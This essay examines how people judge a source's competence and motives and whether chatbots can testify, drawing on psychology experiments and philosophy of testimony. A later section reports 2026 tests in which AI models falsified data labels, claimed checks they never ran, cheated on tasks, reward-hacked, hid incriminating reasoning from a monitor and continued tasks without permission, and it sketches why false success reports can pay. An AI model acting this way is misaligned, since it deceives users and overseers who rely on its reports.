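The participants in these experiments learned who was speaking and what that person stood to gain. The results show that people can use this information when they have it, but not whether they look for it or what they assume when it is missing.

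One experiment comes closer to separating motive from information. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions in turn. After making a first attempt, the second player saw either advice from the first player or, by spying, the first player's actual answer. Competition between the players encouraged dishonest advice and made advice less influential. According to Wu and colleagues, people moved on average 34% of the way towards an answer given as advice and 37% towards one they had spied.

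A spied answer can't be an attempt to mislead, yet people moved their own answers only about a third of the way towards it. This fits the claim that the absence of a motive to mislead does not by itself produce trust. But they may not have been judging the other player's competence, since people in such experiments often give too much weight to their own first answers.

Constant suspicion can also slow learning. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) simulates listeners who hear statements that are true but may be selective. In one example, a researcher funded by a drug company reports that some patients improved and omits that most did not. Simulated listeners who assumed that the speaker meant to inform them learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by persuasive ones. Vigilant listeners, who considered what else the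 speaker could have said, took longer but inferred the truth more accurately, even from purely persuasive speakers. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) similarly models listeners who allow for a speaker's "hidden agenda" and may take a weak argument as a sign that the speaker had no better one.

If most speakers are helpful, assuming helpfulness saves time. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, found that people make this assumption even where it doesn't apply. Their participants had to guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle using clues from four kinds of provider: one who tried to help, one who chose clues at random, and two who tried to mislead without lying. Participants learned efficiently from the helpful provider, closely matching a Bayesian model. But they assumed helpful intent unless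 they received explicit feedback, and even then they adjusted less than they should have according to the model. They usually recognised unhelpful providers but struggled to work out how to respond to misleading strategies.

The random provider matters most here because it had no motive to mislead and was not trying to inform anyone. Someone trying to help might mark two opposite corners of the rectangle, so a learner could safely draw the edges through them. She learns much less about the edges from random points inside the rectangle. People struggled to stop assuming the provider was helpful in this case too, particularly if they had provided clues themselves.

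This seriously challenges the idea that people routinely work out why a source said what it did. They seem able to do so when someone tells them the motives, but otherwise they may assume that the source chose its words to be useful. The shopper could make the same mistake with the chatbot's figure of 2°C. A careful friend would give an exact temperature only if she had looked it up, and would otherwise say something like "it should be fine in the cold". Her precision is a sign of knowledge, but a chatbot can produce an exact figure just as easily without any information to support it.

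## Whether a language model can testify

A friend who gives an exact temperature has chosen to say it and could have admitted that she didn't know. Some philosophers think a chatbot makes no such choice. They regard its answer as a reading, like the number on a thermometer, which would leave no intentions for the benevolence check to assess.

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so and offering this as a reason to believe it. Suppose a man takes simvastatin for his cholesterol, and a doctor who doesn't know this prescribes him clarithromycin, an antibiotic. He asks a chatbot whether he can take both. The chatbot's answer is no, because clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then build up and damage his muscles. The answer is correct, and he believes it. He might have learned this as he would from a pharmacist, or as he learns his temperature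 from a thermometer. Or he may not know it at all and only have a belief that happens to be true.

### The case for treating a model as an instrument

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three assumptions behind the common view that machines can't testify. These are that testifiers must intend to inform, that others must be able to hold them responsible for what they say, and that hearers must be able to trust them rather than just rely on them.

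The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", because they sound like a person making a statement when nobody is making one. Yet a passenger who learns that the voice is automated has no less reason to believe that the train leaves at 9:14. This is perhaps the best argument for the instrument view, because a passenger who still believes the announcement after learning that it has no speaker was probably relying on the railway's timetable system all along.

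Responsibility and trust seem to work the same way. Sanford Goldberg observes that if a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, "but not the computer itself". Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. Someone whose thermometer reads two degrees low may throw it away, but it would be odd to feel betrayed.

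In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, Goldberg (2012) argues that the difference also affects how we should assess the resulting beliefs. When a patient takes a pharmacist's word for something, Goldberg counts some of her thinking as part of the process that produced his belief. If she guessed, his belief is badly formed, however carefully he listened. Goldberg doesn't treat a clock this way, because he regards it as a mere mechanism. Someone who reads the time from a clock that had always worked but stopped an hour ago has reasoned well and been unlucky. If chatbots are like clocks, a user with good grounds for relying on one would also have reasoned well and been unlucky when it happened to invent an answer.

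The comparison with clocks and thermometers has limits. A fuel gauge moves because of the fuel in the tank, but simvastatin has no such direct connection to the words on the man's screen. The model learned to produce those words from text by people who had studied the drug or copied from others who had. The man can also ask the chatbot why the drugs don't mix and judge the explanation on its merits, which he can't do with a gauge.

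*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that ordinary conversation with a chatbot already works like an exchange of testimony. People argue with chatbots and cite them in discussions, and developers encourage this by building systems that use the first person, retract mistakes and apologise. The paper accepts that researchers and other sophisticated users may treat the output as data to verify, and it relies partly on readers' introspection about their own habits. Even if it describes those habits correctly, people could be wrong to treat chatbots as speakers. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems with classifying the output either as testimony or as data, and notes that testimony alone doesn't cover everything people do with chatbots.

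### What theories of testimony ask of the speaker

Philosophers disagree about what turns a belief acquired from someone else into knowledge, though few now go as far as John Locke, who thought that other people's opinions, even true ones, make us "not one jot the more knowing". How people decide what to accept is a different question, as Sperber and colleagues point out.

Reductionists, including Fricker, hold that a hearer gains knowledge only if other things he has learned through perception or inference justify him in accepting what he hears. The man with the two medicines might have such grounds if he had checked the chatbot's earlier answers about drugs against the printed leaflets and found that they agreed. If he asked the chatbot only because his phone was in his hand, he has a true belief but doesn't know. Whether the source is a person matters little to a reductionist, since the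 hearer needs evidence of its reliability either way.

Anti-reductionists think hearers don't need such evidence. Tyler Burge holds that if someone presents a claim as true and we understand it, we may accept it unless we have stronger reasons not to. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought God had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe one another. Tony Coady and others argue that people could never have settled on shared meanings for words unless most of what they said was true. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) suggests that people who accept a model's answer without citations are probably relying on this kind of default.

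Burge's principle, taken literally, seems to cover the chatbot's warning, but the arguments for such principles don't transfer easily to chatbots. Reid was describing people, and Coady's argument concerns a community whose members talk to each other about a world they share. A language model learned from text that such communities wrote. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) says that it "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The paper predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than who said something, where it came from and what counted against it. If so, a warning repeated on thousands of medical pages will probably survive training, while a correction printed in one journal may not.

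The man may also have a stronger reason not to accept the answer, because he has heard that chatbots hallucinate. Such a general warning would defeat his entitlement to accept the answer only if it gave him reason to think that errors were common on questions like his. He has also heard that doctors make mistakes, but he doesn't doubt everything they tell him as a result.

The assurance view, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend, requires much more of the speaker. Moran argues that someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and so gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. If a pharmacist winces when she sees the man's two boxes side by side, he has evidence that something is wrong. If she says "don't take these together", he has her word and can hold her to it. On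 this view, the chatbot's answer can at most be evidence, like the wince. The man might learn about the interaction from it, but not by having someone vouch for it.

A company's offer to vouch for the chatbot wouldn't automatically make its answers more reliable. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) distinguishes accepting responsibility for a claim from having grounds for it. A company that promised compensation for every wrong answer would give the man somebody to complain to, even if it had never checked any answers about medicines. The promise might still be indirect evidence of reliability, since a company that expected many errors would be reluctant to make it.

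Jennifer Lackey argues that hearers learn from a speaker's words rather than from her beliefs, so the statement must be reliable. Her best-known example is a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately from a textbook because her job requires it. Lackey thinks that the pupils come to know about evolution, provided they have some reason to accept what she says and no good reason to doubt it. The teacher doesn't believe what she says about evolution, so she doesn't know it, and she isn't benevolent towards her pupils as Sperber and colleagues define benevolence. The pupils still learn because the textbook keeps her statements accurate.

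The chatbot's warning could meet the same conditions, but Lackey restricts testimony to persons, who "have all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives, and so on". This restriction fits awkwardly with her own definition, which, as Freiman notes, counts communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or the audience reasonably takes it to do so. The chatbot's warning seems to qualify in the second way. The restriction may keep the man's belief from counting as testimonial, but it doesn't explain why a reliable warning would leave him ignorant.

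### Whether a chatbot can assert

If chatbots can make assertions, the man has a speaker to trust. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) sets out a common argument that they can't, because a sincere assertion requires a speaker who believes the claim and intends to communicate it, and chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further, arguing that the outputs have no literal meaning, although it accepts that people can still use them to gain true beliefs and even knowledge.

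Both arguments depend on claims about the minds of language models that other philosophers dispute. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over whether models have human-like abilities to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that participants in these disputes often conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. A better argument would not depend on whether a model can believe anything.

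Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that they serve to describe how things are, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, because it continues a novel as readily as a drug leaflet. A model further trained for correctness may meet it. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that such a model still fails the second requirement, which they derive from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

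If the warning had been wrong and had come from a pharmacist, the man could complain to her, and she might be ashamed or worry about losing her licence. He could also complain to the chatbot or give its answer a bad rating. Enough bad ratings might lead the developer to retrain the model, but unless the model has something to lose, retraining looks more like recalibrating a faulty thermometer than like a sanction. The chatbot might well respond to his complaint with an apology. *Chatbot apologies* argues that this wouldn't be a real apology even if chatbots could assert, because a program can repeat other people's first-person language without having first-person beliefs.

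Mercier thinks that hearers consider whether they can hold a speaker accountable. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives a possible reason for doing so. It argues that people should stake some reputation on what they assert in public, so that others can track how reliable they are. People also track chatbots' records when they compare models. So a chatbot can have a reputation that helps a hearer predict its errors, even though fear of losing that reputation doesn't make it careful.

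Another suggestion is that a chatbot makes proxy assertions on behalf of a person or company, which bears the responsibility. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that an assertion commits the speaker to a particular hearer, and that a proxy can't fill this responsibility gap. He argues that we can't make sense of these conversations without attributing the statements to the chatbot. If so, we have to either widen our notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak. His argument seems to explain how conversations feel better than it justifies holding a chatbot responsible, since people also attribute the statement "turn left" to a satnav.

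In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take the arguments on both sides seriously and conclude that chatbots are "proto-assertors", whose output falls somewhere between asserting and not asserting. Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier called machine output "quasi-testimony" in "Can artificial entities assert?". They pointed out that computers couldn't understand puns or cynicism, and missed small errors that people notice immediately. These differences are now much less useful for telling people and machines apart, since current chatbots can explain a pun.

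Freiman later proposed a separate category, "AI-testimony", which doesn't require the machine to have intentions. For a person to gain knowledge this way, an AI must generate a true claim without another human's direct involvement, and the person must experience it much as they would testimony from a human. A virtual assistant that composes a sentence from current vaccination figures qualifies. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction and a phone that reads out a message from the user's brother don't qualify, because a person wrote the words.

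The definition doesn't mention reliability, which is a serious gap. Suppose the chatbot had produced its warning about the two drugs almost by chance, and would as easily have called the combination safe. The warning would still be true, generated by an AI, and similar to something a person might write, so Freiman's conditions would count the man as knowing what he had learned from a lucky guess. Making the chatbot sound more human would bring it closer to meeting the definition but wouldn't make it more accurate.

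Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that revising such concepts helps much with the questions people want answered, such as when to defer to a chatbot. He suggests that philosophers treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers for a particular question, while keeping track of where the analogy fails. We might treat the chatbot as a pharmacist when asking how much its track record should count, since a good record counts in favor of trusting either. The comparison would mislead us if we asked whether fear of a lawsuit had made the chatbot careful.

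### Whether model output is indifferent to the truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that language models are indifferent to the truth of what they produce. They take the term from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A bullshitter needn't say anything false; for example, a student who fills an essay with impressive sentences about a book she hasn't read may get most of them right.

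Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which is produced without concern for its truth, from hard bullshit, which is also meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that models produce at least the soft kind, because a model's primary goal, so far as it has one, is to produce human-like text. They tentatively suggest that models produce the hard kind too, if designing a system to seem concerned with truth is enough to give it intentions. They object to the word "hallucination" because it implies that the model was trying to perceive the world and got it wrong. On their view, the same process produces both true and false sentences.

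In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) replies that models can bullshit but don't have to. She counts a model as bullshitting when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and she thinks suitable guardrails can prevent this. For example, a chatbot might have to look up each pair of medicines in a drug database before answering. Hicks and colleagues could object that such a system still doesn't care about the truth, since it follows its procedure just as blindly as before. But then it is hard to see why its indifference should worry the man with the antibiotic. In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes judging models by the quality of their output instead of using Frankfurt's account.

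This seems right when the question is what to believe. We rely on a digital thermometer even though it has no concern for whether anyone has a fever. Indifference to the truth is a bad sign in a person because caring about the truth is a large part of what makes her statements follow the facts. A language model's answers can follow the facts without any such concern, because training on mostly accurate text, and then on correct answers, has made accurate sentences more likely. How well this works for a particular kind of question is an empirical matter that calling the answers "bullshit" doesn't settle.

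Hicks and colleagues are more convincing about what users are likely to assume, because a fluent, well-organised answer suggests that somebody has taken care over it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes judging an answer by whether its force matches the evidence the system has, which doesn't require attributing a mind to the system. If a chatbot without access to tracking data produces the sentence "Your package arrives Tuesday", that sentence is unjustified even if the package does arrive on Tuesday.

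### Trusting a chatbot as if it were a speaker

If a chatbot can't vouch for anything, a user who treats it as a speaker is wrong about what it is, but he needn't be wrong about anything else. A passenger who mistakes a recorded station announcement for a live voice can still catch the right train. Suppose a user learns from a chatbot's answer that his medicines shouldn't be taken together, and the answer is right. Whether he knows this depends more on how the chatbot came to give that answer than on whether he mistook it for a speaker.

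Goldberg similarly links knowledge from testimony to reliability. According to the review of *Anti-Individualism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the hearer's belief must be more than accidentally true, which he explains as being reliably produced. But reliability varies between models and between questions. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) follows philosophers who treat warrant as a matter of degree, where enough warrant turns a true belief into knowledge. It notes that the same recommendation may deserve different ratings when it comes from different models.

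It also cites evidence that seemingly irrelevant features of the context can change a model's judgements. The man could therefore ask about the two drugs again in a new conversation, with the names in the opposite order. If the chatbot now calls the combination safe, its first answer was right partly by luck, so he didn't know from that answer that the combination was unsafe. Getting the same answer again is weaker evidence that he did know, because a model that learned a mistake from its training text may repeat it every time.

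The reliability need not come from the chatbot alone. *Socially Distributed Cognition and the Epistemology of Testimony* considers an account of testimony that looks at the social system through which information travels, and requires neither a competent, honest testifier nor a hearer who can check for those qualities. For the man, that system might include the researchers who found the interaction, the regulator that published a warning and the people who maintain a database that the chatbot searches. He could then know about the interaction even if nothing in his conversation confirmed it, much as Lackey's pupils learn from a textbook through a teacher who rejects it.

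Treating the chatbot as a speaker becomes a serious mistake when he draws further conclusions that only a conscientious speaker would justify. Grapefruit juice also raises the level of simvastatin in the blood. If a pharmacist knew that he drank it every morning and didn't warn him, he could reasonably infer that it was safe, because pharmacists are expected to give such warnings. A chatbot's silence is much weaker evidence, even if he had mentioned the juice earlier in the conversation. He might also assume from the chatbot's confident tone that it would have admitted any doubts.

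But treating the chatbot as a simple instrument can mislead him too. A thermometer that is accurate at 37°C is probably accurate at 38°C, whereas a chatbot that is right about one pair of drugs may be wrong about the next. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as increasingly able to pursue "epistemic goals" on their own, for instance by selecting the information people receive. It still places great importance on whether such systems are reliable and fit the norms that individuals and groups apply to knowledge. Asking about reliability is a sensible competence check whether he thinks of the chatbot as a pharmacist or a thermometer. Dropping the benevolence check altogether would be riskier, because the company that decides which information the chatbot selects has intentions even if the chatbot has none.

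## The view that the motive lies with the developer or in the training

On this view, a language model only appears to lack a motive, because the company that runs it has a financial interest and people there decided how to train it. A shopper who finds no commission behind a chatbot's advice may therefore have missed a motive at the company. Users should still check whether the advice is well meant, but by examining the company and its training decisions rather than the model.

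The motive could be the company's, if it earns more when the chatbot answers in a certain way. Or the model itself could have something like a motive, if training rewarded certain answers and left it disposed to give them, whether or not anyone wanted that. These are separate claims, and the two motives can conflict, because the model's disposition may cost the company money.

### The company as author

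The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine of the kind he imagined couldn't be insincere. What it prints follows directly from its internal state, and if it doesn't, the machine has merely broken down. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, replies with the example of a car navigation system. A coffee retailer pays the engineers to make it misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. The engineers have deliberately made the system fail at its function of stating the fastest route, so it hasn't broken down. Nickel counts its directions as insincere "by design".

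The engineers don't need to know where any particular driver is going, which makes the example useful for thinking about chatbots. Nickel also describes computer-generated directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, which mention a roundabout around step 110. Perhaps no human had ever considered that route. The computer supplied the content, but Nickel thinks it would be absurd to hold the computer accountable for it.

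He therefore divides the author's role in two. Suppose Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the brand and exact price to her because he doesn't know them. Lisa decides what to say in the shop, but anyone who wonders why the family wanted whole wheat flour should ask Bart. Nickel calls this "proxy speech", the origin of the proxy view that Löhr criticises. *What Might Machines Mean?* likewise proposes that artificial speakers characteristically act as proxies for their human creators.

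Attributing "this dehumidifier works down to 2°C" to a company therefore means that the company is responsible for the sentence, as Bart is for the flour, because it built the chatbot and offered it to the public. This holds even if nobody there believed the sentence or had heard of the dehumidifier. It makes little sense for the shopper to ask whether the company believes the figure, but she can ask who pays the company, what it rewarded in training, and whether it would lose anything if she bought the wrong machine.

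Williams and Bayne object that advanced chatbots seem to be more than conduits for other people's speech. Lisa is on an errand for Bart, whereas a chatbot answers questions that its developer never thought of. If Lisa told another customer when the next bus left, nobody would take this as a statement by Bart. But a company that advertises a chatbot that answers questions about anything can hardly say that an answer fell outside the chatbot's errand. Still, the broader the errand, the less we can learn about any one answer from the company's intentions.

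Nickel's idea of insincerity also leaves out a failing that is probably more common than the coffee retailer's. Suppose the company knows that its chatbot often invents specifications. It could prevent most of these errors by having the chatbot consult manufacturers' websites, but it doesn't, because each search costs money. Nobody designed the chatbot to mislead, so its answers aren't insincere in Nickel's sense. The company still fails the benevolence condition, because Sperber and colleagues define it so that indifference is enough to fail. The possibility of such indifference seems the best reason to direct the benevolence check at developers.

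### Companies that disown their chatbots

Nickel foresaw that companies might use their proxies to avoid responsibility. An airline whose ticketing system had missed a recent price rise might claim that sales at the old price weren't binding, because they didn't reflect its intentions. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a similar argument by OpenAI, which denied liability in a Georgia defamation case by arguing that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements.

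The law gives such arguments some support. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) explains that direct liability for a civil wrong requires the defendant to have chosen to act, or to have failed to act despite a duty to, and it is hard to say who chose a chatbot's words. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh to argue that existing law can handle such cases, because defamation claims have long rested on the careless design or operation of machines, even when no human meant to make the statement. Companies might also try to claim free-speech protection for what their models produce. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) finds it paradoxical that the law's strongest protections for expression could then cover output that nobody intended or answers for.

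A court can decide who pays for a chatbot's false statement without deciding what the company behind it wanted. The decision matters to the benevolence check mainly because a company that has to pay for its chatbot's errors has a reason to prevent them.

Even a shopper who knows the company's incentives may not know how to use them. If a salesman earns a commission, she can infer which machine he is likely to overpraise. But a company that earns its money from subscriptions wants her to keep subscribing whichever dehumidifier she buys, so she can't infer from that whether 2°C is too high or too low. An advertiser's payment would be more informative, if she noticed it.

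### How training could leave something like a motive

Suppose that during training, human raters compare two answers to the shopper's question. One gives 2°C as the lowest operating temperature, and in the other the model admits that it has no figure for this machine. Raters who can't check the figure may well prefer the first answer because it seems more helpful. Training will then make the model give exact figures more often, even when it has no information. Neither the raters nor the company wanted false figures. Rewarding answers that raters like could produce sycophancy in much the same way.

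The problem may be worse for agents, which are models that carry out tasks and report on their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest report of failure earns a reward of 0.2. A false report of success earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches half of the false reports, lying earns 0.5 on average, more than twice as much as honesty. Honesty earns more only if the grader catches more than 80% of the false reports.

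Nickel suggests that a hearer can temporarily treat a machine as if it had intentions, in a "self-consciously fictional" way, to work out what its words mean. The same fiction can help to predict errors, but only those that lean in one direction and change with what is at stake while the source's information stays the same. If the shopper offered her friend £100 for the right temperature, the friend would still be wrong about cold rooms, but the salesman might well tell her about the returned machines if she offered him more than his commission.

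### Deceptive behaviour in tests during 2026

By this standard, some recent models behave as if they had motives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that examines models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts explaining the harm that inaccurate data would do. At its original rate, Astra would have falsified labels in about 34 of these runs, but it did so in none. Astra could evidently label the data honestly, and the explanation made it more likely to do so.

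However, the explanation may also have made the task look more like a test. In 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment (roughly, how well it does what people want).

In a simpler test, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's final answers failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra's. OpenAI also selected coding tasks to elicit dishonesty, and on these Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for instance by reporting checks it had never run. Other developers' models also misbehaved. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin,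 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them didn't admit it when asked.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. It had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", and she described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within a task's limits. This fits the idea that rewarding persistence can have side effects, although Jain didn't say that such rewards had made the model dishonest. Engadget's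 *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and to reward correct behaviour in further training.

These findings limit the claim that models err only by accident. Suppose the shopper asks a chatbot to check the manufacturer's manual, the page fails to load, and the chatbot answers, "According to the manual, 2°C." The temperature may be an innocent error, but the claim to have read the manual is different, because the chatbot had just received evidence that it hadn't. Still, most of these tests involved agents reporting on difficult tasks, often ones the testers had chosen to provoke misbehaviour, so they don't show how many ordinary factual errors have a similar cause.

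### Where talk of motives misleads

Unlike a salesman, who receives his commission after the sale, a model received its rewards during training and ordinarily gets nothing for the answer the shopper reads. If she asks what the chatbot stands to gain from telling her 2°C, she will find nothing, even if past rewards explain why it gave an exact figure.

The word "motive" may also make her imagine a scheme. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading users' instructions too permissively, which sounds more like carelessness than deceit. It simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its automated monitor flagged no action as part of a broader misaligned plan. This is only moderately reassuring, since the monitor relied on Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal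 incriminating information there.

People also expect a motive to show up across many situations, but a trained disposition can be narrow. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan on reward hacking, which means raising one's score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, did this least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That finding would surprise a user who had concluded from the reward hacking result that the model was honest.

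A model's disposition also doesn't simply reflect its developer's motive. OpenAI lost a product launch because GPT-6.1 Astra was dishonest, so a user who examined only the company's interests would have had no reason to expect the dishonesty.

### Errors that serve nobody

The strongest objection to this view is that many errors, such as the invented temperature, benefit no one, including the developer. Developers also try to reduce such errors. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual mistakes than Sol when tested on conversations in which users had reported them.

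Looking for an interest behind these errors does more harm than good if it leaves the shopper reassured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the developer's interests explain 10 of those. If she investigates a similar chatbot and correctly concludes that its developer has no such interests, she should lower her estimate of the error rate only from 10% to 9%, but she may feel much safer than that small drop justifies.

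The two forms of the view explain different errors, and some errors fall outside both:

| Error | Developer's interest | Disposition from training |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recommends a worse machine because its maker pays the developer. | Explains it. | Adds little, unless the developer trained the preference into the model. |
| It claims to have read a manual that failed to load. | Usually doesn't explain it, since the developer suffers if users find out. | Explains it if training rewarded false reports of success. |
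| It gives an exact but invented temperature. | Explains at most why the developer lets it answer. | May explain why it gives an exact figure, but not why the figure is wrong. |
| It repeats a wrong temperature that many websites have copied. | Doesn't explain it. | Doesn't explain it. |

A defender of the first form could trace the invented temperature to the developer, who decides how much evidence the chatbot needs before it answers and may set the threshold low because customers dislike hearing "I don't know". *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* holds that the institutions that set such a threshold remain responsible for defending it. It is fair to criticize a developer that sets it too low. But a low threshold lets through correct answers as well as false ones, so knowing about it doesn't tell the shopper which answers to doubt. For that, she would need to know how often the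 chatbot is right about household appliance specifications, whatever its developer's intentions.

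## Whether people keep the two judgements apart

Even if the shopper is satisfied that a chatbot's developer means well, she still has to ask whether the chatbot knows anything about cold basements. She will ask if people weigh both motive and knowledge, but she may not if their vigilance is mainly a defence against self-interest. If she judges competence and benevolence separately, she can think a chatbot both harmless and ignorant, but if the two judgements blur into one good or bad impression, she may also credit a source that seems harmless with knowledge it doesn't have.

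### A speaker who is sincere but slanted

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment on why audiences discount some speakers. Wood describes the procedure in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), which Eagly supervised. Students read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal, which might ruin it financially, or make gradual changes, which might ruin the river permanently. The description left the students neutral. They then received part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side.

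Some students learned that the lawyer had earlier ties to industry or to environmental groups. Others learned that he was speaking to company workers or to a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. So his position was sometimes what the students would have expected and sometimes the opposite.

People may expect a lawyer with a history in environmental groups to honestly see every dispute from the environmental side. Eagly and her colleagues called this expectation a knowledge bias, meaning that people believe the speaker's view of the facts is slanted. People may instead expect a lawyer addressing environmentalists to say whatever will please them. This is a reporting bias, meaning that people believe the speaker is unwilling to say accurately what he thinks.

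The lawyer was less persuasive when his speech confirmed either expectation. But students who attributed his position to his past still judged him sincere, while those who attributed it to his audience judged him insincere. If the students had formed only a general impression of him, those who thought his past had slanted his view of the facts should also have found him a little dishonest. Adults can evidently doubt that a speaker's view is accurate and still think he is sincere.

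These two biases only roughly match competence and benevolence. A reporting bias is a failure of benevolence, since the lawyer doesn't intend to share what he thinks is true. A knowledge bias affects his competence, because his view of the facts is wrong, but he may still know more about rivers than anyone else in town. His errors also go in a predictable direction, so a listener can try to correct for them, which she can't do with plain ignorance.

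### Why an unexpected position adds force

Wood explains the results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. The discounting principle is a version of explaining away. If an audience can explain a statement by the speaker's past or his listeners, it is less inclined to think that the facts led him to make it. According to the augmentation principle, the audience is more inclined to think so if he made the statement in spite of such pressures, because the facts must have been strong enough to overcome them.

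Bayes' rule gives much the same result. Suppose the evidence is equally likely to favour an immediate overhaul or gradual change. The table uses invented numbers to show how likely each speaker is to call for an overhaul in each case, and how strongly a listener who hears that call should believe that the evidence favours an overhaul.

| Speaker who calls for an overhaul | Chance if the evidence favours it | Chance if it doesn't | Warranted belief |
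|---|---|---|---|
| Former environmental campaigner | 95% | 70% | 0.58 |
| Former company lawyer | 60% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Well-informed speaker with no ties | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Uninformed speaker with no ties | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The company lawyer is more convincing here than the well-informed neutral speaker, because he would so rarely call for an overhaul without good evidence. This assumes that he has looked at the evidence. If he had simply quarrelled with his old employer, the listener would learn little about the river from his change of side. Having no ties does not in itself make a speaker convincing, since the uninformed speaker has none either and gives the listener no reason to change her mind.

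In most of the earlier experiments that Wood reviews, audiences rated speakers who took unexpected positions as more honest, sincere and impartial, and also as more expert. Audiences may have failed to separate the two judgements, or they could have made them separately and reasonably inferred both honesty and expertise from the same speech, as in Shafto and colleagues' model, because someone who argues against his own side has probably looked into the matter.

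### Bias without dishonesty

Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, argue that some earlier researchers conflated bias with untrustworthiness. Courthouse News reports that in one of their experiments 169 undergraduates read an invented story in which Roger, one of a group of aid workers, recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu. When participants learned that he had worked there before, they thought him biased and found his suggestion less credible. They still considered him trustworthy, likable and an expert in the field, according to Science 2.0's *Fake news or just bias different from our own*.

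Wallace compares him to a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. Nobody believes her, even though they don't think she is lying.

Roger's case resembles that of the lawyer with the environmental past, except that the participants also rated Roger's expertise highly. They therefore doubted him without thinking him ignorant or dishonest. This can still count as a judgement of competence, since competence in Sperber and colleagues' sense means having true information, and a slanted expert has less of it than he thinks. But if so, asking people whether somebody is an expert is a poor way to measure how competent they think he is. Birnbaum and Stegner had also treated bias and expertise as separate properties of a source in their used-car experiments, where the seller's friend could be an excellent mechanic.

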